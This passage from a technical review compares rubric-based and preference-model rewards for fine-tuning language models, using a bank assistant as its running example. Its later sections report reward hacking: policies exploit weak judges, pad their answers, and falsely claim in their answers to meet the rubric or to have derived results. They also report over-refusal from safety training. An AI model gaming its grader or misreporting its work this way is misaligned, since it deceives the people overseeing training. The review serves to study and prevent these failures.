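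The experiment can't show whether behaviour learned in SFT survives reinforcement learning, because the GRPO runs started from a base model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy on Gemini's answers to compare SFT with reinforcement learning.

### Rubrics against a judge's overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues report that rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31%, in relative terms, over a baseline in which GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In a stronger baseline, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer against a reference written by an expert or a better model. Neither baseline used a preference model trained on comparisons, so the experiment tests whether a judge gives a better reward with a rubric than without one.

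In one set of runs, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the plain rating by 12 points. Giving the judge a reference answer instead of a rubric closed 7.8 points of that gap, so the reference answer apparently supplied much of the information. In the table, even the weakest rubric beat the rating against a reference, but only by 0.3 points, which means little on 1,000 prompts, although Gunjal and colleagues call the improvement significant.

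The advantage also varied with the judge. In runs on the researchers' own medical dataset, rubrics added 4.7 points when the judge was a 7-billion-parameter model, 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini and only 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter model. Rubrics may therefore help most when the judge is weak, although the pattern isn't regular enough to rely on.

HealthBench is itself a collection of rubrics, so the rubric-trained models had trained on something close to the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, their gain over the plain rating was at most 7%. Training again began from a base model, with SFT as a separate arm.

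### Rules that are the same for every prompt

Gunjal and colleagues found that four fixed criteria produced a weaker model than rubrics written for each question. They attribute this to the fixed criteria missing what each question required and the mistakes a model was likely to make on it. Their explanation is relevant to the bank because its rules are also the same for every prompt.

But besides being more general than the tailored rubrics, the fixed rubric was shorter, with four criteria instead of an average of 7.5, and weighted them all equally. The equal weights probably weren't the problem, because removing the importance labels from tailored rubrics in a separate test raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. The fixed rubric's narrower coverage may have hurt, since keeping only the essential criteria in tailored rubrics lowered the score to 34.9%.

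Removing the criteria for common mistakes left the score at 37.2%. The bank's ban on refund promises is a criterion of this type. However, the test measured average quality over 1,000 medical conversations. It didn't count how often the models made these mistakes, so a rule against a rare but serious error could have worked without changing the score.

He and colleagues added the same two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as lengthy self-praise and the other against answers that stop mid-sentence. Without these criteria, their model tended to pad its answers with claims that it had followed all the instructions, but it stopped doing so when they were included. They describe this result without giving rates, but it suggests that a fixed criterion can control behaviour across many prompts if it describes something a judge can recognise.

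Their main results are also relevant because a developer can put deployment rules in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation begins. A model fine-tuned on several thousand expert-written rubrics generated the training rubrics, and the reward was all-or-nothing.

| Benchmark | Before | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF: complex instructions in one message | 60.7% | 66.4% |
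| AdvancedIF: instructions from earlier in the conversation | 51.0% | 56.4% |
| AdvancedIF: instructions in the system prompt | 42.4% | 51.5% |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4% | 40.3% |
| IFEval | 89.9% | 90.0% |

The largest gain was in following system prompts, where the test conversations average 11 turns and nearly 10 criteria. A model trained this way learns to follow whatever rules the system prompt contains, so the bank could depend less on behaviour stored in the weights. But even after training, the model broke at least one rule in nearly half of these conversations.

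AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge both grade answers with rubrics, and AdvancedIF is all-or-nothing, like the reward. The gains therefore partly reflect training on the kind of grading the tests use. IFEval checks answers with programs instead of a judge, and its score hardly changed, so there is no sign that rubric training made the model worse at simple instructions. But without a preference model for comparison, nobody can tell whether these results are due to the rubric.

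He and colleagues also tried partial credit for each criterion met, which averaged 53.6% on AdvancedIF, compared with 58.1% for all-or-nothing credit. With partial credit, the score for complex instructions in one message apparently fell from 60.7% to 49.8%, while the score for instructions from earlier in the conversation rose from 51.0% to 64.4%. Every other model in the paper does better on complex instructions in one message, so He and colleagues may have swapped the 49.8% and 64.4%. If the scores are correct, training on a rubric badly damaged an ability the model already had.

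### Safety training and the loss of tool use

*RUBAS* is a clearer case of training that puts an ability at risk. It trained AI agents to refuse dangerous tasks and use tools safely, then checked whether they could still call tools correctly on ordinary tasks. Only 118 of the 2,353 training tasks were harmless, so a policy could earn a high reward by becoming unhelpful. To guard against this, the rubric includes criteria for helpfulness as well as for safe tools, tool inputs and replies.

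One arm of the study trains on preferences, but those preferences come from rubric scores. For each task, Qwen3-8B produced 12 candidate answers, and direct preference optimisation trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This arm therefore compares training methods, not sources of reward. The closest thing to a preference model in the study is Qwen3Guard, a learned 8-billion-parameter classifier that labels behaviour as safe or unsafe.

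These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where a lower risk score is better and a higher tool-use score is better:

| Training | Average risk | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 83.7% |
| GRPO on the rubric | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| GRPO on the safety classifier | 26.0% | 79.2% |
| GRPO on simple rules about refusal and tools | 24.2% | 80.8% |
| Direct preference optimisation on pairs the rubric chose | 37.6% | 60.7% |
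| SFT on safe examples | 39.1% | 57.6% |

The rubric made the agent safest, and all three GRPO runs preserved tool use about equally well. Direct preference optimisation, using scores from the same rubric, lowered tool use by 23 points. The choice of algorithm can thus matter more for preservation than the choice of reward. Part of the loss may come from the peak learning rate, which was more than twice the one Viswanathan and colleagues chose for the same algorithm.

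The choice of reward made a much bigger difference for GLM-4.7-Flash. Training on the safety classifier or the simple rules reduced its tool-use score from 68.4% to zero, and two more runs with different seeds failed the same way. Training on the rubric raised the score to 71.0%. The classifier rewards any safe answer, so a model can stop calling tools without losing reward. A preference model might have avoided this collapse, because people comparing answers would notice an assistant that does nothing.

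The authors also removed parts of the rubric one at a time, which tests more directly whether naming a behaviour protects it. Qwen3-8B's tool-use score fell from 83.7% to 79.5% with the helpfulness criteria and to 77.4% without them, so including them prevented about a third of the loss. This modestly supports writing a threatened behaviour into the reward, though a gap of 2.1 points between single runs could be chance.

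### The missing experiment

None of the studies reviewed here trained an SFT checkpoint on both kinds of reward and measured its SFT-taught behaviour before and after each run. Viswanathan and colleagues had most of what this comparison requires. Outside their main experiment, they fine-tuned the base Qwen2.5-7B on WildChat conversations, but they started the checklist training from the base model rather than the fine-tuned copy. They also did not use a preference model in those runs.

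The bank could run the comparison itself at moderate cost. Each training run in Viswanathan et al. took about three hours on one machine with eight GPUs. Grading the answers against checklists took 92 hours on the same kind of machine, or 40 hours with five scores per criterion instead of 25. The bank has far fewer rules to grade against, and it already has the SFT checkpoint and the test conversations.

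## Rewards that combine rubrics with preference models

The bank could train on both rewards at once, using a rubric to enforce its rules and a preference model to reward kind or clear replies. Whether the fine-tuned model keeps following the rules depends on how the bank combines the two scores.

### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest way is to add the scores. A gate adds the preference score only if the answer meets the required criteria, so a reply that breaks a required rule keeps its rubric score but gets no credit for pleasing people. A constrained method leaves the required criteria out of the score and makes them a condition on the policy:

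maximise E[preference score] subject to P(answer meets the criteria) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the share of violations that the developer will tolerate.

The table applies all three to the replies about the overdraft fee, with the ban on refund promises as the only required rule.

| Answer | Rubric | Preference | Added | Gated | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, meets all four | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
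| B, too long | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| C, promises a refund | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | ruled out |
| D, wrong language, no citation | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

When the rubric and preference scores are added, C wins, because its lead in preference score is larger than the points it loses for the refund promise. The gate and the constraint both rule out C, but then B wins, because annotators liked its longer explanation and the bank didn't require the word limit. A wins if the bank makes the word limit a required rule as well.

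*ReCode* (2025) applies the usual argument for a gate to code generation. It counts a learned score for the model's reasoning only if the program passes its tests. If the score were simply added to the test reward, the policy could raise the score without writing better code.

Adding a constant to every preference score can change which answer wins under a gate. It makes no difference under addition, because GRPO compares answers only with one another. If the bank's preference model gave scores 3 points lower, A would get −0.8, B −0.5 and D −2.9, while C would keep its 0.6 and win because it failed the gate and avoided a negative preference score. The bank therefore has to shift the preference scores so that passing the gate never lowers an answer's reward.

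Unlike a gate, a constraint lets the developer set a limit on how often violations occur. Constrained algorithms commonly penalise violations and adjust the penalty during training, raising it while violations exceed the limit. In the earlier KL example, the bank would choose the rate of refund promises, and the algorithm would find the penalty that produces it. But the algorithm can count only the violations that the judge detects.

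### Why the larger spread dominates a sum

In the bank's group, the preference scores have a standard deviation of 0.94 and the rubric scores have one of 0.21. Although the bank gave the two scores equal weight, a typical difference in preference score therefore moves the sum about 4.5 times as much as a typical difference in rubric score. To put B ahead of C, the bank would have to multiply the rubric score by at least 1.67, and A wins only when the multiplier exceeds 4. The right multiplier also changes from prompt to prompt, since the spread of preference scores can vary.

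One remedy is to normalise each reward within its group before adding them. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains language models as judges, does this with a variant of GRPO called GDPO. For the bank's replies, it means adding the two advantages that each answer already has:

| Answer | Rubric advantage | Preference advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.21 | +0.08 | +1.29 |
| B | +0.73 | +0.51 | +1.23 |
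| C | −0.73 | +1.04 | +0.31 |
| D | −1.21 | −1.63 | −2.84 |

A now wins narrowly, but C's total is still positive, so training would reinforce the refund promise. Equal spreads give the rubric a fair share of the reward but don't guarantee that any one rule prevails. Normalising the refund rule as a separate reward would help. C, the only one of the four that breaks it, would get −1.73, more than enough to cancel the +1.04 from the preference model.

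As noted earlier, normalising makes a near tie count as much as a clear difference. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, avoid this by putting every component on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracting the group's average and multiplying by a fixed 6. In a side experiment, the one model tested learned faster with this method than with division by the standard deviation. Scores on the same scale can still have different spreads. If a judge rates every reply 7 or 8 out of 10 for general quality, the rating will hardly affect a sum in which rubric scores run from 0.5 to 1.

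### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI researchers found another way to set the weights. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, began with a preference model trained only on helpfulness, from comparisons that included no unsafe requests. They added a score built from propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The total reward was

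R = R_preference + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where φᵢ is one of these probabilities, or the probability that the answer belongs to a class such as "ideal" or "unacceptable", and wᵢ is its weight.

The researchers fitted the weights instead of choosing them by hand. For each of 6,700 prompts, they generated four answers of known rank, for example a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights until, as far as possible, the total reward for each better answer was at least 1 point higher than for each worse one. This solves the scaling problem because each rule gets enough weight to outweigh the preference model's score. If the bank fitted weights to its one group of replies, the refund rule would need a weight of 1.9 for A to beat C by 1 point, and the word limit would need 1.4 for A to beat B by the same margin. A already leads D by 1.6 points,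 so that pair requires no extra weight.

Mu and colleagues trained a model about the size of GPT-4 in three ways. Team members then graded the answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Training | No unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preference model | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Preference model with human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
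| Helpfulness preference model plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Training with rules removed more than half of the unsafe answers and added about one refusal per hundred safe requests. Training on human safety data removed all of the unsafe answers, but the model then refused 15% of safe requests. The model trained with rules has the higher F1 score, which combines the first two columns, because F1 weights both kinds of failure equally. A developer for whom one unsafe answer is worse than ten needless refusals would choose the human data. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, the model trained with rules avoided unsafe content 96.0% of the time, and the one trained on human data did so 99.8% of the time.

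The human-data version did even worse at first, refusing every safe request in the test set after the first training run. The annotators had given too few needless refusals a low rank, so the preference model hadn't learned that refusing could be wrong. The bank would face the same risk if its comparisons contained few replies that promise refunds.

The largest grader judged the propositions correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the smallest. Policies trained with small graders refused more safe requests.

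Chen and colleagues classify these rewards as atomic rubrics, alongside HealthBench's criteria and the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues. Much of that later work, including the checklist runs, kept the graded propositions but dropped the preference model.

### Meta's constrained method

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) applied constraints to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at Meta, starting from their own SFT checkpoint. They sorted prompts into five tasks and gave each task its own judges. Mathematics answers had to be correct, for example, and chat answers had to be factual and could not refuse a harmless request. Some judges were programs and others were language models. An answer counted as a violation if any of its judges rejected it.

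The method first converts the preference score into a probability of beating a stored baseline answer:

R = σ(r(answer) − r(baseline))

An answer that violates a constraint gets 0 instead. Suppose the bank uses its SFT example as the baseline and the preference model scores it 1.2, the same as A. Then A gets 0.50, B 0.60, D 0.17 and C 0. σ is always above 0, so a violation can't outscore a compliant answer. This removes the trap described above. A further factor reduces the reward as an answer becomes more probable than it was under the starting model, and falls to zero at a set limit.

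Xu and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the rate of violations falls towards zero as training continues. The proof assumes that the judges' verdicts are correct.

They also tried a version based on direct preference optimisation. It pairs the compliant answer with the highest preference score against the violation with the lowest. With only the refund rule as a constraint, the bank's pair would be B over C, which is the lesson the bank wants to teach. With all four rules as constraints, the pair would be A over D. The method would then leave out C, the violation that people find most attractive, because the preference model already gives D a lower score.

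In the experiments, the model trained with ordinary PPO eventually lost much of its ability on two coding benchmarks, while the one trained with the constrained method kept improving. The constrained method also beat PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, 12.5% on Arena-Hard and 2% on IFEval. The coding result is relevant to preservation because the SFT data included coding examples. But the method also separated the tasks, calibrated the preference scores and changed the optimiser, so the constraints may explain only part of its advantage.

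*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) and *Think Smarter not Harder* (2025) extend the method to mathematics. The second paper's underlying reward is based on matching the known answer, so it needs no preference model.

### When constraints crowd out the task

Training with a reward made only of checkable rules can make the rest of an answer worse. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on prompts that combined an ordinary request with several code-checked constraints. One prompt combined a question about the price at which a flower shop would make the most profit with requirements to use certain words and meet a minimum length. The trained model ignored the question and repeated the required words over and over.

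To counter this, the researchers added a preference model that affected only answers with a constraint reward above zero. Those answers gained 1 point if their preference score was above 7, roughly the average, and lost 0.5 otherwise. IFBench, the researchers' new benchmark, tests constraints that the model never saw in training.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
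| After SFT and direct preference optimisation (starting point) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then GRPO on constraints alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Then GRPO on constraints with the gated preference score | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The preference score restored most of the lost chat quality, but the model kept less than half of its IFEval gain and about a quarter of its IFBench gain. Part of that shortfall may have come from the combined run's settings, which were 8 answers per prompt and 1,100 steps instead of the usual 16 answers and about 2,000 steps.

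The drop on AlpacaEval is a real loss, but it isn't a behaviour regression in the sense used here, because even the constraint-only model scored well above the SFT model's 12.4. Reinforcement learning undid gains from the earlier preference training, and another preference model was the natural choice for protecting them.

The gate in this formula also lets an answer collect the bonus when it meets only some of a prompt's constraints, because its reward is still above zero. With the group's average preference score as the threshold, the bank's replies score 2.0 for A, 1.9 for B, 1.6 for C and 0 for D. A scores highest, but C is above the group's average of about 1.4, so training would reinforce its refund promise. A gate protects a particular rule only if breaking that rule is enough to lose the bonus.

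### Is a separate preference model needed?

Weng and colleagues replace the preference model with an overall rating from a general language model. Their full reward averages three scores: a rubric that GPT-5 writes for each prompt, the overall rating, and the share of code-checked constraints that the answer meets. The weight of the rating falls steadily to zero over 800 training steps. Early on, a rating 4 points higher out of 10 could offset a refund promise that lowered the bank assistant's rubric score by 0.4. Halfway through, the rating would have to be 8 points higher, and by the end no rating could offset the promise.

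They tested the parts on a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made using only SFT, keeping the prompts, settings and amount of training the same. Another run used only Skywork-Reward-V2. WritingBench uses a language model to grade longer pieces of writing.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork preference model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall rating | 64.6 | 53.2 |
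| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall rating and code checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

This experiment directly compares a rubric and a preference model from the same SFT checkpoint, with measurements before and after RL. The preference model improved writing but slightly lowered the IFEval score, while the rubric improved both. However, SFT had taught this model to reason, not to follow the constraints in IFEval, so the table measures how well the model learned to follow instructions more than how well it kept behaviour it had already been taught.

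The rubric may not explain the better IFEval result either. The same judge did equally well on IFEval when it gave a plain rating, which suggests that a 35-billion-parameter judge was better at spotting missed instructions than an 8-billion-parameter preference model. The runs also didn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, so the size of Skywork's updates depended on the scale of its scores.

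The full reward, which uses no preference model, scored slightly higher than Skywork on writing. But no run added Skywork to the rubric, so it is unknown whether the two together would have scored higher.

The hybrid reward did little harm to abilities it didn't measure. After training, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored within a point of its earlier results on three mathematics and science benchmarks. Weng and colleagues also tested Rubicon-Preview, which other researchers had trained on rubrics from the same Qwen model. That training had raised its Arena-Hard score from 30.6 to 39.2 but lowered its IFEval score from 85.4 to 82.7, whereas the hybrid reward raised IFEval to 87.5. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that training on a rubric can weaken instruction following.

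*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) also does without a trained preference model, in this case for creative writing. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of answers on one criterion at a time, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, the method adds a criterion and gives it half the total weight. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On an automated fiction benchmark, the trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, against 57.5% for a model trained on a fixed rubric with absolute scores.

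This would suit the bank's goal of kind replies, since a judge can often tell which of two replies is kinder. It would enforce the refund rule poorly, because the judge must pick a winner even when neither reply promises a refund, and training would then act on a meaningless difference.

### Which part holds a rule in place

The most relevant evidence on preservation comes from an ablation by Mu and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model on ideal refusals and then ran reinforcement learning with the helpfulness preference model alone. This model was safer than one trained without those examples, but less safe than one that also had the rules in its reward. The shortfall could mean that the preference model weakened the refusals or that the rules improved on them.

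Removing the preference model on safety prompts and leaving only the rules made the assistant refuse safe requests slightly more often. Skipping the SFT examples had a similar effect. Both the preference model and the SFT data thus helped keep the assistant useful.

Code checks have the clearest effect on exact requirements. In the runs by Weng and colleagues, they added 3.5 points on IFEval, while adding the overall rating to the rubric added 1 point. In a separate test, the researchers graded the same 16 answers to each of 100 prompts ten times. The top-ranked answer met every checkable constraint 48.0% of the time without code checks and 69.5% with them. The checks also made an answer's advantage change sign less often between gradings.

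Either a preference model or a rubric can reward the quality of an answer. Pyatkin and colleagues needed a preference score to repair their model's answers because their constraints did not cover the user's request. Rubrics written for each prompt do cover it, and in Weng and colleagues' runs they raised the writing score by 7.5 points without a preference model. The bank's five rules are closer to Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints. On their own, they would reward a polite reply in the right language that never explains the fee, so the bank needs a second signal from either a preference model or criteria about each question.

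### Do gates waste training signal?

The preference model can teach the policy which compliant answer is better only if at least two answers in a group pass the gate. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of passing, only about 6% of groups of eight contain at least two that pass. When Pyatkin and colleagues had five models answer prompts with up to five constraints, even the best model met every constraint only 26% of the time. The models also tended to fail on the same prompts, so a strict gate would remove the preference signal on the hardest prompts.

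The objection is much weaker for behaviour that SFT has already taught. If the bank's SFT checkpoint follows each of the five rules 96% of the time, independently, about 82% of its replies pass a gate that requires all five, and practically every group of eight contains several passing replies.

Larger groups also reduce the waste. At a 5% pass rate, 84% of groups of 64 would contain at least two passing answers. Xu and colleagues sample more answers for tasks that need more exploration. When no answer passes, one version of their method trains on the stored baseline answer instead, provided that it meets the constraints. The bank could use the original SFT example as that answer, so a failed group would replay one SFT example. A developer can also leave partial credit for the rubric outside the gate, as in the bank's table, so that less serious failures still score higher when every answer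 fails.

Discarding some of this signal is desirable. The preference model correctly ranks C as the most pleasing reply, but the gate is meant to keep the policy from learning that ranking.

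## Training runs in which models exploit their rubrics

Even with a gate in place, a long training run gives the policy thousands of chances to find rule-breaking wording that the judge fails to detect, such as a disguised refund promise at the bank. The policy can also raise its score by meeting every criterion while getting worse at something the rubric leaves out. For example, the bank's replies might follow all five rules but make the fee hard to find among irrelevant advice. Researchers call both of these problems reward hacking.

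### Separating judge errors from gaps in the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers at regular checkpoints but did not influence training.

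Researchers can use the panel to tell whether the training judge or the rubric is at fault. If the panel applies the same rubric as the training judge but fails an answer on a criterion that the judge passed, the judge has probably made a mistake. The panel can also compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without. If it prefers the trained model's answers only when it has the rubric, the rubric probably omits something important.

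To track judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they find the criteria that the training judge now passes but failed at the previous checkpoint. The rate is the weighted share of these new passes that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ wᵢNᵢJᵢ / Σ wᵢNᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of a criterion, Nᵢ is 1 if the training judge has newly passed it, and Jᵢ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the bank's judge starts passing 40 test replies that it previously failed on the citation rule, and all three panel members find no citation in 26 of them. The exploitation rate for that rule is 26/40, or 65%.

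Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the estimate conservative, but the panel still makes mistakes. In a test on answers from older models, its unanimous rejections matched the verdicts of medical and scientific experts with a macro-F1 of about 0.80.

| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
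| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's new passes were false credit. Part of the increase in that share may reflect a lack of genuine progress, since it is calculated only from new passes. The panel's score rose from 24.6% for the original model to 37.9% by step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

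Scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training, followed a similar pattern. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also exploited the weak judge, and their exploitation rate rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small models. Every run included a KL penalty (β = 0.01), which evidently didn't prevent the exploitation.

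### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false passes from the four runs and used language models to sort them by cause. The examples in the table come from the bank.

| Judge's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a compound criterion | 32.9% | Passes "states the fee and cites the policy page" without a citation |
| Accepts fewer items than the criterion requires | About 3% | Passes a list of two fees when the criterion asks for three |
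| Credits something the answer never says | 17.9% | Assumes that a sympathetic reply about fraud includes a handover |
| Accepts a claim without its required reason or qualification | 16.6% | Passes a fee without the condition under which it applies |
| Accepts something related but different | About 8% | Counts a link to the home page as a link to the policy |
| Accepts general relevance to the topic | 21.1% | Passes a reply that discusses overdrafts but never gives the fee |

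The largest single cause was compound criteria that answers only partly met. The judge had been instructed to pass a compound criterion only if the answer met every part, so a careful prompt wasn't enough. This is a good reason to split such criteria before training.

Atomic criteria would still leave a lot of room for error. Splitting criteria addresses the 36% of cases in the first two rows and perhaps the 16.6% in which a reason or qualification was missing. In the other 47%, the judge inferred content or matched it too loosely, which can also happen when a criterion makes a single claim. The study didn't include a run with split criteria, so the benefit is unknown.

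The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. The bank could therefore collect examples of likely mistakes early in a run and use them to test a replacement judge.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

The strong judge's medical run shows what happens when most verdicts are correct. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

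| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward including content. About 90% of their weight goes to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% goes to criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something. An extra sentence may therefore satisfy one more criterion, while a needless or false sentence usually doesn't lower the score. Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria for required content, but they also contained more false claims.

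The model regressed on qualities the rubric omitted, much as the theorem on omitted attributes predicts. The original model wrote fairly short, relevant answers, and training made them longer and less relevant because nothing in the reward favoured brevity or relevance. This isn't a behaviour regression in the strict sense, because the original model wasn't an SFT checkpoint. But a habit from SFT would face the same pressure if the rubric omitted it and longer answers made it less common.

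Naming a behaviour in the rubric didn't always protect it either. Criteria that forbid something, such as inventing eligibility rules, made up 5% of the weight. The model complied with them 59.4% of the time before training and 53.0% afterwards. The bank's refund rule in the earlier example is also a prohibition, but it has 40% of the weight, so breaking it would lower the reward far more.

The panel's preference for the original model may be overstated. The panel didn't have the prompt-specific rubric, but its instructions were to rate concision and relevance, pay special attention to false claims, and mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Judges with a more neutral prompt might have objected less to the longer answers, and the study didn't measure which answers people preferred. All three panel members did rate the trained model lower overall, but each run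 used only one seed.

### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

A policy can also exploit a judge by praising its own answer. Earlier researchers had seen models add lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the judge to rate the advice as relevant. *OPD Before RL* documents a severe case and suggests that prior SFT can make this behaviour more likely.

The study compares SFT with distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning. Both methods use a larger teacher model that is given the rubric. For SFT, the teacher wrote complete answers under instructions to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric. For distillation, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher guided it token by token. Both versions were then trained with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the judge.

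After 600 training steps on science questions, the researchers searched the answers for references to the rubric and claims of correctness. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, this time with instructions to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each content criterion.

| Preparation | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
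| Distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model prepared with SFT wrote that it had derived the result, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric. It got full marks. The distilled model gave actual formulas and scored 0.648.

Once this behaviour had spread, the reward could no longer correct it. In 41.2% of groups from the SFT version, all eight answers had a perfect rubric score, so GRPO couldn't use the rubric to favour an answer with real content over an empty one.

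The proposed explanation is that the student learned to claim compliance by imitating some of the teacher's answers, and reinforcement learning made these claims more common because the judge rewarded them. A second run makes this explanation less certain. The teacher's instructions in that run asked for a complete answer and didn't mention maximising a score, but the policy found another shortcut, writing outlines that told the reader to "discuss" or "provide" the required content. A search for these outlines flagged 42.6% of answers by step 896, and regrading lowered the score from 0.677 to 0.362.

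The damage may also vary between checkpoints and judges. On held-out science questions, GPT-4o-mini, also instructed to ignore unsupported claims, scored the 7-billion-parameter model prepared with SFT at 0.815 and its distilled counterpart at 0.829.

The bank should not preserve everything that SFT taught if the examples contained phrases a judge might reward. For instance, its staff might have started many replies with "In line with our policy, here is the exact fee", and a judge could accept that sentence in place of the fee or the link. The staff should remove such phrases from the examples before SFT, since reinforcement learning might otherwise make the model use them more often.

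### Over-optimisation of preference models

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as training against a learned preference model continues, answer quality rises, peaks and then declines. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this result in *Rubric Dropout* and find a similar curve with rubrics.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. By step 600 of the science run, Claude's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak. Claude could be too strict, but they point out that a constant bias wouldn't make one score fall while the other rises.

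More recent work on preference models also found losses during training. Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained with ordinary PPO lost much of its coding ability, and Lamparth and colleagues found in 2026 that penalising length led a policy to become overconfident instead. These experiments used different models, tasks and amounts of training from the rubric runs, so they can't establish which reward fails sooner. That would require training the same checkpoint under each reward until well past the peak.

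Exploitation is usually easier to diagnose with a rubric than with a preference model, because a stronger judge can regrade each criterion and find, for example, that the false credit comes from the citation rule. A preference model gives only a single score. However, the rubric score alone does not show that exploitation is happening. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter models earned about 95% to 98% of the available reward on training questions while their answers to the test questions got worse.

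Faults caused by missing criteria are hard to see under either reward. A preference model might penalise a bloated or off-topic answer even without a rule against it, as the panel did when it judged without a rubric. But some preference models have learned to favour long answers and lists, and would encourage the same padding.

A rubric is also simpler to repair, since this requires no new comparisons. Known remedies for preference models include combining several models, averaging their weights and separating out the effect of response length. These require developers to train additional reward models, and a 2024 study found that combining them reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Repairing either reward doesn't erase what the policy has already learned, so the bank would probably need to return to an earlier checkpoint.

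### Better judges and criteria against bad behaviour

The clearest evidence is for using a stronger judge. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, on the 1-to-7 scale. But judges without the rubric still preferred the original science model in most comparisons.

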